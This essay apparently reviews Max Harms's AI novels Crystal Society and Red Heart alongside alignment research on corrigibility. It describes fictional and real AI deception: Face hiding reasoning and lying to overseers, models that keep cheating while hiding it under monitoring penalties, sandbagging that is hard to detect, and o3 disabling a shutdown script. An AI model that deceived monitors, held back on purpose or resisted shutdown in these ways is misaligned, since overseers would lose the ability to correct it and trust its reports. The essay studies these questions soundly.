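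The reader hears the whole plan and knows that the robot says it is "glad" to have caused alarm because the word makes it sound more human. Most readers will be relieved when Gallo gives up and leaves. They have known the secret all along and hoped that nobody would find it out, which almost makes them accomplices. Grace, a reviewer on Goodreads, was fascinated to watch the siblings work together while knowing that discovery could get them killed. For the rest of their time in Rome, the siblings can work on several secret projects at once while a single polite robot answers questions. Much of the escape depends on their guards believing that the robot has only one mind, when it has six.

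The scientists partly caused this by deleting whatever alarming behaviour they could see, which taught the siblings to hide it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a simple version of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they penalised it for writing such things, it largely stopped writing them but continued to cheat.

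### The case for doubting Face

After Gallo and the students have gone, Face marvels at how foolish humans are. She wonders why they are so bad at seeing through lies, and what it must be like to follow an argument too poorly to notice a trick. Her remarks also apply to the reader, though it is easy to enjoy them as if they were about somebody else. A reader who has spent a chapter inside the robot feels like one of the siblings, but has no access to the shared memory where a sibling could check her claims. Like Naresh, the reader has only the finished sentences of a mind with its own goals.

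Face wants human esteem and is telling this story to humans, so telling it may be one more way to get that esteem.

The books offer plenty of support for both premises. In the prologue Face begs her listeners to believe her, and a little later begs them again. She calls the story a testament to her victory and an account of how she became a god. In the epilogue she asks them to call out to her and celebrate her name. Near the end of Harms's third book, Vision repeatedly simulates Face to find out what she was planning, and the simulated Faces keep trying to escape and contact the last surviving humans. Face evidently tries to reach these people whenever she gets the chance.

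This means that Face would want to tell her listeners such a story whether or not it was true. The story may still be true, but her insistence that it is true is very little evidence.

Face wants to be known as well as adored, which might keep her honest. If she invents a heroine, the humans will adore the heroine and still not know Face. But she was happy to let Mwamba love an invented teenager from Zaire.

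An unreliable narrator is one whose account the reader has reason to doubt. The critics James Phelan and Mary Patricia Martin pointed out in 1999 that narrators can be unreliable about what happened, what it means, or what is right and wrong, and that a narrator can fail in one of these ways but not the others. Hardly any reader will trust Face's values. Her knowledge of events is also clearly limited. She knows her siblings mainly by what they choose to share, so she would sometimes be wrong about them even if she were honest. For example, she is slow to find out about Safety's robot-run bunkers, and Myrodyn secretly gives Heart unlimited strength.

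She also holds things back. She tells the story after the war, so when she introduces Growth as the brother who wants to be stronger in all things, she already knows that his copy will overrun the Earth, but she doesn't mention it. That is concealment by the definition above, but nearly all storytellers do it, and readers accept it for the sake of suspense. Agatha Christie went further in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), whose narrator skips over the few minutes in which he committed the murder. Face usually describes her own misdeeds at the point in the story where she commits them.

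It is harder to explain how she could know what happens in the chapters told from other viewpoints. She may have learned some of it from the colonists' minds she copied. Vision read the brains of everyone in the Nexus, and the copy of Face that narrates the last chapter can see part of what Vision knows. There is no similarly clear explanation for how she knows what Avram Malka was thinking in the first book. According to the prologue, her agents will also adapt the story for its listeners, and some details will get lost. Some of these scenes may be reconstructed or invented.

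### Does she confess too much?

The narrator admits things she would surely have left out if she wanted to flatter herself. She mentions the fake profiles and the actors she fired for telling the truth. She tells humans that she wanted them to fear her, and that their suffering had little to do with her Purpose. In the third book, she says flatly that she opened an airlock in a station full of people because she needed more time. These admissions make her seem truthful, but they don't prove that she is.

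But Face also uses confession as a tool. At the start of Harms's third book, she can communicate with the Indian technicians only by text. She truthfully tells them that Socrates was never a single mind, that she lied to Zephyr, and that other parts of the robot have escaped and are dangerous. She explains to the reader that she wants to make the technicians curious about her and distract them from the operating system she is faking, rather than to look trustworthy.

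Face mixes falsehoods with the admissions in her message. She says that Naresh's mistake produced good parts and bad parts, that she is the part that wants humanity to thrive, and that anyone who ever spoke to Socrates was really speaking to her. But in the first book, Dream wrote the speech that saved the robot from Gallo, and Heart wrote the one that made Myrodyn smile. Although the message is a trick, Face finds parts of it painful to write, and she seems sincere in thinking it will be good to come clean.

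Readers feel trusted because she tells them about the trick, but that feeling is weak evidence that she is being honest with them. In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described swindles in which the victim believes he is helping to cheat somebody else. He doesn't suspect his partners, because he has seen them being dishonest on his behalf.

Face's present audience also gives her a reason to confess. Athena keeps these people comfortable and ignorant, so anyone who tells them ugly things will seem honest by comparison. This works on nine-year-old Xandra. Athena warns Xandra that Zephyr is only Face, lying to steal her, and offers her a sedative and a video game. Xandra answers that even if Zephyr is lying, at least Zephyr doesn't treat her like a baby. Most of Face's victims lived in a world that no longer exists and are strangers to her listeners, so she risks little by admitting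 what she did to them.

Face has confessed while being dishonest before, so her confession to the reader is only weak evidence of honesty. But she told the technicians that she wanted humanity to prosper, while she tells the reader that she wanted fame. I don't see what she would gain by inventing the less attractive motive, so I would believe her about Rome. I trust the epilogue less, because by then the Purpose has become knowing yourself and being free to choose how you grow, which sounds much more like what she told the technicians.

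### The promise

In the last chapter, Athena sends a recording to the copy of Face that Vision is running under Mars. It shows Zephyr coming to collect Xandra. Athena agrees to let the girl go if Zephyr will leave the other humans to her and let them live in peace. Zephyr promises, and the recording ends soon afterwards.

The copy, which counts itself as both Zephyr and Face, concludes that Athena altered the recording and faked the promise to keep it away. The promise would forbid it from reaching more humans. Yet the copy accepts the rest of the recording, which helps it reach them, and even infers from it that Athena's ethics won't let her block a person who chooses the truth.

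The copy may be right. Just before the promise, it feels something tickle its mind, which could mean that it has noticed an edit. Athena has a motive, and she is not especially open. But in the same recording she offers to erase a grieving child's memories, and a forger who wanted to look good would probably have cut that. If Face's embarrassing admissions make her story more believable, Athena's offer should make the recording more believable too.

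Harms leaves open whether the promise was genuine. If it was, Face breaks it throughout the trilogy, which she is using to call to the people she swore to leave alone. She also has the most to gain from a false account here. Her listeners might forgive her for deceiving Mwamba, but they would have good reason to send her away if they believed she had meant the promise.

### Could an AI explain itself this clearly?

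Even when Face lies to the reader, she can say which sentence was a lie, who wrote it and what it was for. She understands her motives much better than she understands how she works. When Gallo asks how the robot repaired itself, it replies that it doesn't understand its design as Gallo does and has no words for how things feel inside its mind. The siblings are stalling, but the answer is partly true, because they don't understand the technical details of how they work. Face even skips the memory of her own creation as irrelevant to the task at hand.

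Present-day models readily explain themselves, and researchers can sometimes check those explanations against what happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer, another worked out that its last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

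The model's explanation was wrong, but there is no sign that it was a lie. To lie, the model would have needed the right explanation and a reason to hide it. Anthropic suggested that it had learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. In another example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model started from the number a calculation was supposed to reach and found steps that led there. The copy of Face under Mars may be doing something similar with the recording, and may sincerely believe its conclusion.

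People do this as well. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a callosotomy patient a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere could see and a chicken's foot that only his left could see. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a picture of a shovel. His speech came from the left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the snow. When asked why he had picked the shovel, he sincerely answered that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

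The reasoning that models write out before they answer often omits what influenced the answer, so these models may be less like Face than they seem. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a trick earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the trick almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

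These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR found that when a hint took real work to exploit, models nearly always showed the work. In its survey of earlier tests, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are also substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, meaning that their written reasoning reflects what drove the answer. But it also describes models that seem faithful and are still hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. In the same way, Face's account of the Growth she knew in Rome is accurate but leaves out the most important fact.

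Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that activity to the model during an unrelated conversation and asked if it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing, so it wasn't guessing.

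In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to reply that it had meant the word and to give a reason for it. Its answers thus depended partly on its internal state, as an honest report should, but Lindsey could also make it claim an intention it had never had. Nobody in the trilogy's first chapters can do this to Face, though her siblings can read her thoughts until she learns to hide them.

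### Doing worse without saying so

An AI could also deceive people by doing less than it can. Suppose a developer asks a model to help with safety research, and the model drops a solution that works or makes up an obstacle. Suppose also that it finishes 20% of its tasks when it tries its best and 12% when it holds back, and that it never mentions holding back.

A robot that invents an obstacle to get out of a task would fit easily into *Crystal Society*, where Face would tell us who thought of it and what he hoped to gain. A developer whose model does this sees only poor work. The model may have a plan, or training may have left it with a habit it can't describe. An open refusal would be much easier to deal with, because the developer would know about it.

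Gallo is better placed than this developer because she can point to a question from the robot that a machine with no interest in survival shouldn't ask. A single failed task is very weak evidence that the model is holding back, because the model fails most tasks even when it tries. If the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be trying, in which case it fails 80% of the time, or holding back, in which case it fails 88% of the time, then one failure should raise the developer's estimate that it is holding back from 50% to only about 52%. The developer would need roughly 330 safety tasks, and as many comparable tasks on which the model does try, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of this size with an ordinary statistical test, even if every task were independent of the rest.

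## Corrigibility in Red Heart, seen from outside

A developer who suspects a model of holding back would much rather have one that reports its own faults without being asked. Researchers call an AI with this sort of disposition corrigible. "Corrigibility" (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, introduced the term to the field. The term describes an AI that cooperates with what its makers see as a correction, even though a goal-driven machine normally has reasons to resist. Such an AI lets its makers change it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the fault, and it builds the same qualities into any AI it creates.

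Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described something more active in a 2017 essay with the same title. He wanted an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, fix it if he hadn't, stay informed, and keep effective control of whatever it gained on his behalf. Harms calls the person or group in this position the principal, a word economists use for someone who delegates work to an agent.

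### The price of an off switch

Suppose a machine expects to get 10 units of whatever it wants if it keeps running, and 0 if its makers switch it off. It will sacrifice up to 10 units to stay on. If sabotaging the switch uses up 3, the machine still ends up with 7. Choosing a nicer goal doesn't help, because a machine that wants to make the world good will think the world needs it to keep running.

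If the makers reward the machine more for being off than for staying on, it will try to make them switch it off, perhaps by frightening them. With a reward of 12 for being off and 10 for staying on, it will give up as much as 2 to make them do it. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a discussion with the former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms called the extreme case SleepyBot, a machine whose only goal is to be off. If you keep it on, it may threaten to murder your whole family so that you pull the plug.

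Soares and colleagues examined a reward of exactly 10, which leaves the machine with nothing to gain by causing or preventing a shutdown. This approach is called utility indifference, and they identified a flaw in it. A machine that earns the same whether or not anyone can switch it off has no incentive to maintain the switch. If it builds a successor that will earn 10 units, and a working off switch would use up 1 of them, the machine will leave out the switch to keep that unit, even though its makers would gladly give up the unit to have the switch.

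Harms compares this work to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. Organs need each other to survive, and he thinks an AI's willingness to switch off will last only as part of corrigibility as a whole.

### Corrigibility and nothing else

Harms would give the AI a single goal, which is to empower certain people to guide, correct and control it. He calls this Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Potham and Harms (2025) proposed it for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. Under CAST, the 10 units in the example disappear, because the AI has no project of its own that a shutdown would interrupt. It cures diseases or makes paperclips only because its principal wants it to, and the principal makes the moral judgements.

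Harms expects obedience to follow from this. He asked the 80,000 Hours interviewer to imagine a hungry man telling such an AI that he had made a mistake by designing it to be perfectly corrigible, when he wanted an AI that was perfectly corrigible and also ordered him lunch. The AI's goal is for him to succeed in fixing its flaws, so it orders lunch.

But an obedient AI needn't be corrigible. Suppose a spy is in the server room, about to tamper with the AI, and the principal, who doesn't know this, orders it to shut down. A merely obedient AI shuts down without mentioning the spy, while a corrigible one warns him first and then shuts down. If it refused to shut down until he had dealt with the spy, it would be taking the decision away from him, even if it was right about the danger.

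Harms also thinks that a corrigible AI would jump in front of a car to save its principal, since a dead principal can't correct anything, but wouldn't lock the principal in a tower for safety. He didn't count GPT-5 as corrigible. OpenAI could retrain it at will only because the model was too weak to stop anyone, and Harms calls such a system merely correctable.

### A secret from the principal

Harms gave Yunna corrigibility as her only goal in *Red Heart*, partly to work out what such an AI would be like. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt recalls a scene in which Bai says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her principal. She replies that she will report both what he said and his attempt to keep it secret.

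The second report probably matters more to the principal than the first. Bai's embarrassment may be trivial, but his request shows that a member of staff has tried to communicate in a way the principal can't monitor. A merely obedient AI could have kept quiet, since nobody had ordered it to pass on gossip. Yunna also tells Bai what she is going to do, so she doesn't deceive him either. She still breaks the rules most people expect in a private conversation, as Lunt notices.

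Harms told Doom Debates that much of the book came from noticing a connection between corrigibility and Confucianism. One Goodreads reviewer enjoyed an ideological character citing the Rectification of Names, the Confucian teaching that a society goes well when rulers, ministers, fathers and sons all live up to the names of their roles. When a disciple in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, asks how to serve a lord, Confucius tells him not to deceive the lord but to stand up to him openly. The AI that warns its principal about the spy does something similar, although it then obeys.

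Confucius would probably have disliked what Yunna does to Bai, though. In another passage, a duke boasts of a man so upright that he testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is what uprightness means. Yunna behaves like the son who testified. However fond of Bai she is or seems, nothing she owes him could outweigh what she owes her principal.

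By the end of the novel, Bai spends most of his time talking to Yunna. Srdjan, a Goodreads reviewer, calls her Bai's best friend and closest confidant. But Bai can't tell her the most important fact about himself, that he works for the CIA, because she would report it.

### Whom she answers to

A corrigible AI needs a principal, but the idea of corrigibility doesn't determine who that should be. According to Srdjan, the project's director stalls the Communist Party while subtly trying to make Yunna loyal to himself. If Yunna answers to the state and the director is only its deputy, he is like the spy in the server room, and she should report him. If she answers to the director, he is adjusting his own AI, and she should help him. She could behave perfectly in either case, but the results for China would be opposite.

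Harms imagines a real-world case in which a company is the principal and its customers are merely users. If a customer asks for help with a bioweapon, the AI refuses on the company's behalf. If a customer says he is developing a vaccine and needs help setting up a laboratory, the AI checks with the company's staff first. If someone writes claiming to be the head of the company, a sensible AI treats the claim as evidence that may be false.

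Bayesian Investor found the novel's treatment of shared control "frustratingly brief". He reads Harms as implying, without much justification, that large numbers of people may have to give up on influencing the leading AI. A voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century could provide part of the missing justification. Suppose three officials control an AI by majority vote and must choose between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the first official ranks them A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two votes to one.

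If the officials vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the plan. An AI that drew up the agenda could obey every vote and still decide the outcome, which is the kind of power a corrigible AI should not have. Having a single principal avoids this problem but gives that principal all the power.

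*0. CAST*, the opening essay of Harms's series on corrigibility, warns that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and that a superintelligent one must answer only to "wise representatives". Suppose, with invented numbers, that his method raises the chance of humans keeping control from 20% to 80%, and that the people in charge are as likely to be tyrants as not. The chance that decent people end up in control rises from 10% to 40%, and so does the chance that tyrants do. Harms accepts this objection and says that people will have to solve both problems, keeping control of AI and keeping tyrants from being the ones who control it. The setting of *Red Heart* makes the second problem hard for readers to forget.

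Bai worries that both governments see Yunna only as a tool. But Harms says that a corrigible AI should act much like a tool and think of itself as a means to its principal's ends, so if Yunna is what her makers intended, the two governments understand her better than Bai does. For Bai to be right, she must have some purpose of her own, which would mean that the project has failed, even though he likes the result.

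In Srdjan's account of the finale, Bai knocks out an armed soldier, gets into a running gun battle, and evades a tactical team for several minutes with help from the facility's AI. An AI that answered to the people who sent that team shouldn't have helped him, so either this one answers to somebody else by then or it isn't corrigible.

Another Goodreads reviewer, Eddie, thought the ending was "about as good as humanity can hope for". A third complained that Harms rushes through the aftermath in the last few pages. Since Yunna's developers never get proof that she is corrigible, a good outcome shows only that they were right or lucky. Harms doesn't offer their project as a model to copy, and he told Doom Debates that even a team that took every precaution he could recommend would probably get everyone killed. He would rather nobody built a superintelligence for now.

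### What Bai can see

Readers see Yunna only as Bai does, and at their first meeting he has to give her two tests to find out how clever she is. Harms said in the debate that models from a few years earlier failed both tests, while the best models at the time could pass one but not the other. The host, Liron Shapira, liked the scene so much that he tried it on ChatGPT, which did worse than he had expected.

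Intelligence is fairly easy to test from outside because a machine can't easily fake a solution it doesn't have, although it can fail on purpose. Sincerity is harder because an insincere AI has a strong motive to appear sincere. When Yunna reports Bai's secret, she does what a corrigible AI would do, but a scheming AI might do the same, since exposing a junior colleague's small embarrassment is an easy way to earn the principal's trust. Harms told 80,000 Hours that developers shouldn't rely on what an AI says about itself and should instead train it on actions, by putting it in situations where someone really tries to modify it. That is good advice, but an AI that knows people are watching can also fake its actions.

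The friend of Harms who reviewed the book found Yunna believable, largely because she is "very much like a human". This is slightly awkward for Harms, who complains that the AIs in other people's fiction are mostly humans with superficial changes. But an AI seen only from outside is hard to portray any other way. Face's messages to the man in Tanzania presumably read like a teenager's, and a reader who saw only those would have found her very human as well. Readers know how strange Face is because they can read her thoughts. They see only Yunna's conversation, which she must have learned from people.

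Several reviewers also couldn't see Yunna growing more capable. Harms's friend wanted more of the transition from something like ChatGPT to the coherent mind that Bai meets. A reviewer in January 2026 was disappointed not to see her improving herself. Srdjan thought the story would be much the same without the AI. Eddie disagreed. His favourite parts were watching Yunna develop and seeing the researchers come to depend on her. He pointed out that it is easy to promise to shut down a machine, but much harder to do it once the machine has become everyone's best friend.

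Harms wanted progress in Red Heart to feel like "day after tomorrow", after the wild acceleration of the Crystal trilogy. Shapira enjoyed the book but wanted more spectacle. An employee in a remote compound might well experience a breakthrough as a new set of permissions and a rumour that things are going well, so the book's vagueness is realistic even if it frustrates readers.

Srdjan kept waiting for a twist that never came. He thought Yunna might have known all along that Bai was a spy and might be secretly helping him, or might have arranged for the Party to take away Bai's friend, a more sceptical safety researcher, so that the pliable Bai would replace him. Until the last chapters, neither Bai nor the reader could have told whether she was doing these things. Srdjan's suspicions are a sensible reaction to a powerful mind that he can't see into.

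*Red Heart* shows Yunna from outside, but it gives an inside view of Bai, who is hiding his real goals. His official job is to make sure that Yunna isn't hiding hers. His colleagues see a diligent man who says the right things, and the alignment team sees much the same in Yunna. Harms told Doom Debates that some readers had noticed this parallel between hunting for spies and checking whether an AI is only pretending to share its makers' goals. Bai passes the project's checks despite being disloyal, which should worry anyone who relies on similar checks for Yunna.

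Readers trust Face because she confides in them about her lies, but Bai's trust in Yunna also has a different basis. Yunna never takes his side against her principal, so his trust has to rest on her being predictable and open with him. That is a better reason to trust someone than shared secrets, because a liar can share secrets with one person while deceiving another. But Bai is also lonely and Yunna is always willing to talk, which is much the same reason Face's forty-three partners trusted her.

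### A chapter told by Yunna

A chapter from Yunna's viewpoint could have answered Srdjan's questions by showing whether she knew that Bai was a spy, what she thought of his request for secrecy, and whether she minded when the director tampered with her. If Harms had written it in the third person and reported her thoughts as facts, most readers would have accepted them.

She would be harder to believe as a first-person narrator. Readers would have to ask whom she was addressing and why, as they do with Face. A corrigible narrator would presumably be reporting to her principal and would include whatever he needed to know to correct her, but a deceptive one would try to produce an identical report.

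Even a sincere Yunna might be wrong about herself. If she were nearly corrigible, with one flaw she couldn't inspect, she might sincerely say that she wanted nothing except to help her principal correct her. Harms would like a corrigible AI to suspect itself constantly, so a well-made Yunna would probably admit that she might have such a flaw. Her admission would be useful to her engineers, but it wouldn't tell them where to look for the flaw.

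Harms could settle all of this for Yunna by deciding what is true of her, but he can't establish through fiction whether any real training method would produce a mind like hers.

### Whether anyone could build her

Lunt doubted that anyone could instil corrigibility in the next few decades with anything like current techniques. He wrote that it "seems as hard as instilling any specific value", which nobody knows how to do. A commenter replied that developers evidently can instil some goals, and that the parts of an AI that wanted corrigibility would work to overcome the parts that didn't. Lunt answered that this wouldn't help if nobody could make any part want corrigibility.

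Harms agrees with much of this. He doesn't think present methods could reliably produce even SleepyBot, or an AI that just wants to make as much diamond as possible. But he argues that the goal developers choose affects what happens if they fail to instill it exactly. A failed SleepyBot might conquer the world so that nobody could switch it back on. A nearly corrigible AI might discover a trick that would make it misbehave, report it to its principal, and suggest a fix. Corrigibility could therefore still be the best goal to pursue, even if it is as hard to achieve as Lunt thinks.

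Harms's example of a nearly corrigible AI is one that is 99% corrigible and cares 1% about paperclips. Suppose it scores its options by adding 0.99 for being fully corrigible to 0.01 times a paperclip score. If the paperclip score can't exceed 1, staying in the laboratory is worth at least 0.99 and escaping at most 0.01, so it stays. If the score is the number of paperclips, and escaping would yield a million of them, escaping is worth 10,000. The percentages are the same in both cases, so you can't predict what the AI will do from them alone. When the interviewer asked how you would know which side wins, Harms answered, "You don't." He added that anyone who tries this is threatening every person and animal on Earth.

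Gillen thinks corrigibility is a very good target, and he prefers it to trying to give an AI human values because it leaves some room for mistakes. But he objects to the method of finding flaws and patching them. Harms had borrowed an image from Christiano in which corrigibility lies at the bottom of a basin. An AI that starts somewhere on the slope helps its makers correct it, which brings it closer to the bottom, where it helps them more. Gillen persuaded Harms that this image makes the process sound too easy. A marble rolls down a slope gradually, but a small change to a network can greatly change its behaviour, so one bad correction could throw the AI out of the basin.

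A patch can also hide a flaw without removing it. Suppose an AI has ten flaws and its developers can see signs of five. They add training examples until all five signs disappear, but the training removes only three of the flaws and teaches the AI not to show the other two. Seven flaws remain, and the developers' tests no longer detect any of them.

Gillen's other main objection is that corrigibility may be simple to Harms without being simple for a network to learn. Networks tend to learn whatever fits their training most easily, and that may look nothing like a tidy human concept. Harms replied that corrigibility is at least much simpler than moral philosophy, and that any simpler goal, such as maximising diamonds, would certainly kill everyone. This is a fair argument for preferring corrigibility to the alternatives, which Gillen had already granted, but it gives little reason to expect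 training to produce it.

But if a nearly corrigible AI has any other goal left over, the drives that Omohundro described give it a reason to get rid of its corrigibility. In *0. CAST*, Harms wrote that he didn't know whether this incentive or the pull towards correction would be stronger. By late 2025 he was gloomier, and expected developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before the AI was truly corrigible, unless they had a much better theory of how minds work.

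### The formula that rewarded disaster

Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, and his definition turned out to be dangerous. The AI was to maximise its principal's power, which he measured by how much better things go, according to a given set of values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on others. Let *f*(*h*, *r*) be what the AI brings about when the principal really holds values *h* but asks for what someone with values *r* would want. In a simplified form, her power is the average of

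*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′)),

where *v* and *v*′ are two independent random choices of values. In both terms the principal really holds *v*′, and *v* does the scoring. In the first she asks for what *v* favours, and in the second for what she really wants.

Suppose people can value only tea or coffee, with equal probability. Getting the favoured drink scores 1, getting the other scores 0, and poisoning the whole town scores −100. An obedient AI serves whatever the principal asks for. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 when *v* and *v*′ are the same and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, so the average is 0.5.

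Another AI can read the principal's mind. It serves the drink she asks for if she doesn't really want it, and poisons the town if she does. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the difference is −100 − (−100) = 0. When they differ, it is 1 − (−100) = 101. The average is 50.5, so the formula rates this AI about a hundred times higher than the waiter. In practice, people nearly always want the drink they ask for, so this AI would nearly always poison the town.

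Harms meant the formula to describe what a safe AI should want, but because of the minus sign, subtracting a catastrophe counts as a gain, so the formula would reward an AI for ruining the world. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the mistake. Harms found it himself while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. He had already warned readers not to trust his mathematics, and he now advised discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. He still believes that corrigibility is the best target.

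### Testing for corrigibility

Harms told 80,000 Hours that he had searched the literature and found essentially no experiments on corrigibility as he understands it. He wanted somebody to build a benchmark of short scenes involving an agent and a principal, in which models would score points for choosing what a corrigible agent would do next. He thought a single researcher could build it. He also proposed a survey that needs no AI. Researchers would explain corrigibility to ordinary people and ask them how a corrigible agent would act in various situations. If their answers varied widely, corrigibility might be several ideas with one name.

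Other researchers have studied the narrower question of whether models accept a shutdown. For "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

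Failing this test is good evidence that a model isn't corrigible, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is, since a merely obedient model would pass and so would SleepyBot. In a better version, suggested by the spy in the server room, the experimenters could let the model discover something alarming that its principal doesn't know, order it to shut down, and see whether it mentions the discovery before it stops.

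### An invented 2023 and an invented China

Harms admits that the premise of *Red Heart* is unrealistic. He set the novel in an alternate 2023 with more advanced AI, and invented a Chinese state that began taking AGI very seriously in the late 2010s and cares enough about safety to build a CAST agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no sign of a real secret project on that scale, and that China's leaders seemed more interested in keeping up with the West than in leaping ahead of it. He finds the investment more believable than the concern for safety. In the debate he called a huge, centralised Chinese investment "pretty plausible", because he thinks China is much better than the West at large state projects.

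He began with a Chinese spy in an American laboratory, but found it boring to write about the sort of people he meets every day in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he swapped the countries. He then read memoirs, histories and novels about China. While he was writing, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with a cheap and capable model, and he felt that real events were getting ahead of his story.

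Most reviewers liked Harms's portrayal of China, though few claimed to know the country. Lunt praised its realism while calling himself "utterly unqualified" to judge it. Srdjan compared the book to Ursula Le Guin's anthropological science fiction and felt that he was reading about a truly different culture, rather than Western office life with Chinese details added. The NetGalley page quotes Alexis Wu, a historical linguist who grew up in China, praising Harms for avoiding the usual tendency to exoticise the country. It also quotes a senior AI executive named Zhang San, the standard Chinese placeholder name, like John Doe, so the executive probably wanted to stay anonymous. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books. One commenter thought Bai's philosophical talk with his boss was insane, and would have found it a bit more plausible if the two had been binge drinking after work.

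Srdjan found Bai less convincing than the book's portrayal of China. Bai betrays his country because he hates the Party, which hurt a teacher he had liked at school, and he never seems to doubt that he is right. Srdjan couldn't believe that a man who had spent his first eighteen years in China would hand its secrets to its main rival without inner conflict. He also found Bai much too relaxed for someone who faces torture if caught, and whose family would suffer too. He thought Bai sounded like a secret libertarian at a progressive technology company. This weakens the book's best parallel, because a spy who hardly feels the strain of pretending can't show readers much about what pretending would be like for an AI.

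## What the novels do to readers and to language models

By May 2026, *Red Heart* had 43 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 4.3 stars, and 15 reviews. In March of that year, *Crystal Society* had 815 ratings and 84 reviews, and *Crystal Mentality* had 300 ratings and 22 reviews. Lunt wrote in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, when *Red Heart* had one review, that *Crystal Society* had 81. The new novel seems to have brought the older one about three more reviews in its first few months. Lunt considered the trilogy's obscurity evidence against the idea that good work rises to the top.

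These figures leave out some readers. Harms gives *Crystal Society* away on his site, and one Goodreads reader preferred a podcast recording of its first two thirds. Even if the true audience is ten times larger, it is much smaller than that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was a *New York Times* bestseller.

Some of the readers are influential, though. The 80,000 Hours interviewer quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that *Crystal Society* belongs to "a very tiny subset of AI stories that are not bloody stupid". Yudkowsky has thought about dangerous AI for longer than almost anyone, so his praise is some evidence of the book's quality, but he is also Harms's colleague and shares most of his views. When asked what was good about the book, Harms mostly criticized others for flaws such as robots that are always cold and logical. He said that anyone who has talked to Claude knows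 it is nothing like that.

### Readers who say the books changed them

Harms says a decent number of people have told him they got into AI safety because of his fiction. One of them commented under his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (November 2025) that the Crystal trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about the subject. The books had helped this reader understand a few ideas, mainly the difference between a mind that is faster than ours and one that is better in kind, and this led the reader to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

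Readers rarely write to an author about a novel that didn't affect them. Suppose 5,000 people read *Crystal Society* and it makes 25 of them worry about AI. Another 25 were about to start worrying anyway but credit the book. Harms hears from fifty grateful readers, and he would hear from the same fifty if all of them had been about to start worrying anyway. People who choose a 559-page novel about AI are unusually likely to be in that group.

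The commenter's story is still better evidence than a general statement that a book changed someone's life, because the commenter explains which idea came from the book and what they did next. It is good evidence that the trilogy can have this effect, but it gives almost no indication of how often this happens.

Another comment describes something closer to a survey, taken at a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Some attendees looked for questions that would divide the group in half. The first that did was whether people were there because of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long piece of fan fiction. This sample included the half who had come for other reasons, but it left out readers of the book who did not attend. Harms came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he doubts that the fan fiction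 did more for the movement than Yudkowsky's essays.

### Why a story might persuade

The essay opens with Ronald Reagan, who in 1983 watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan ordered a security review and learned that the real problem was much worse. The first federal directives against hacking followed. Harms gives many more examples, including the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read about atomic bombs in H. G. Wells before he worked on nuclear chain reactions. A commenter adds the British health secretary who ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*.

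Like the letters from readers, this list leaves out the cases where a story had no effect, such as films that presidents watched and forgot. Harms knows that this makes it weak evidence. He grew up on *Dune* and became a transhumanist, but he allows that some inborn disposition may have caused both. So he also gives five reasons, independent of the anecdotes, to expect stories to change minds.

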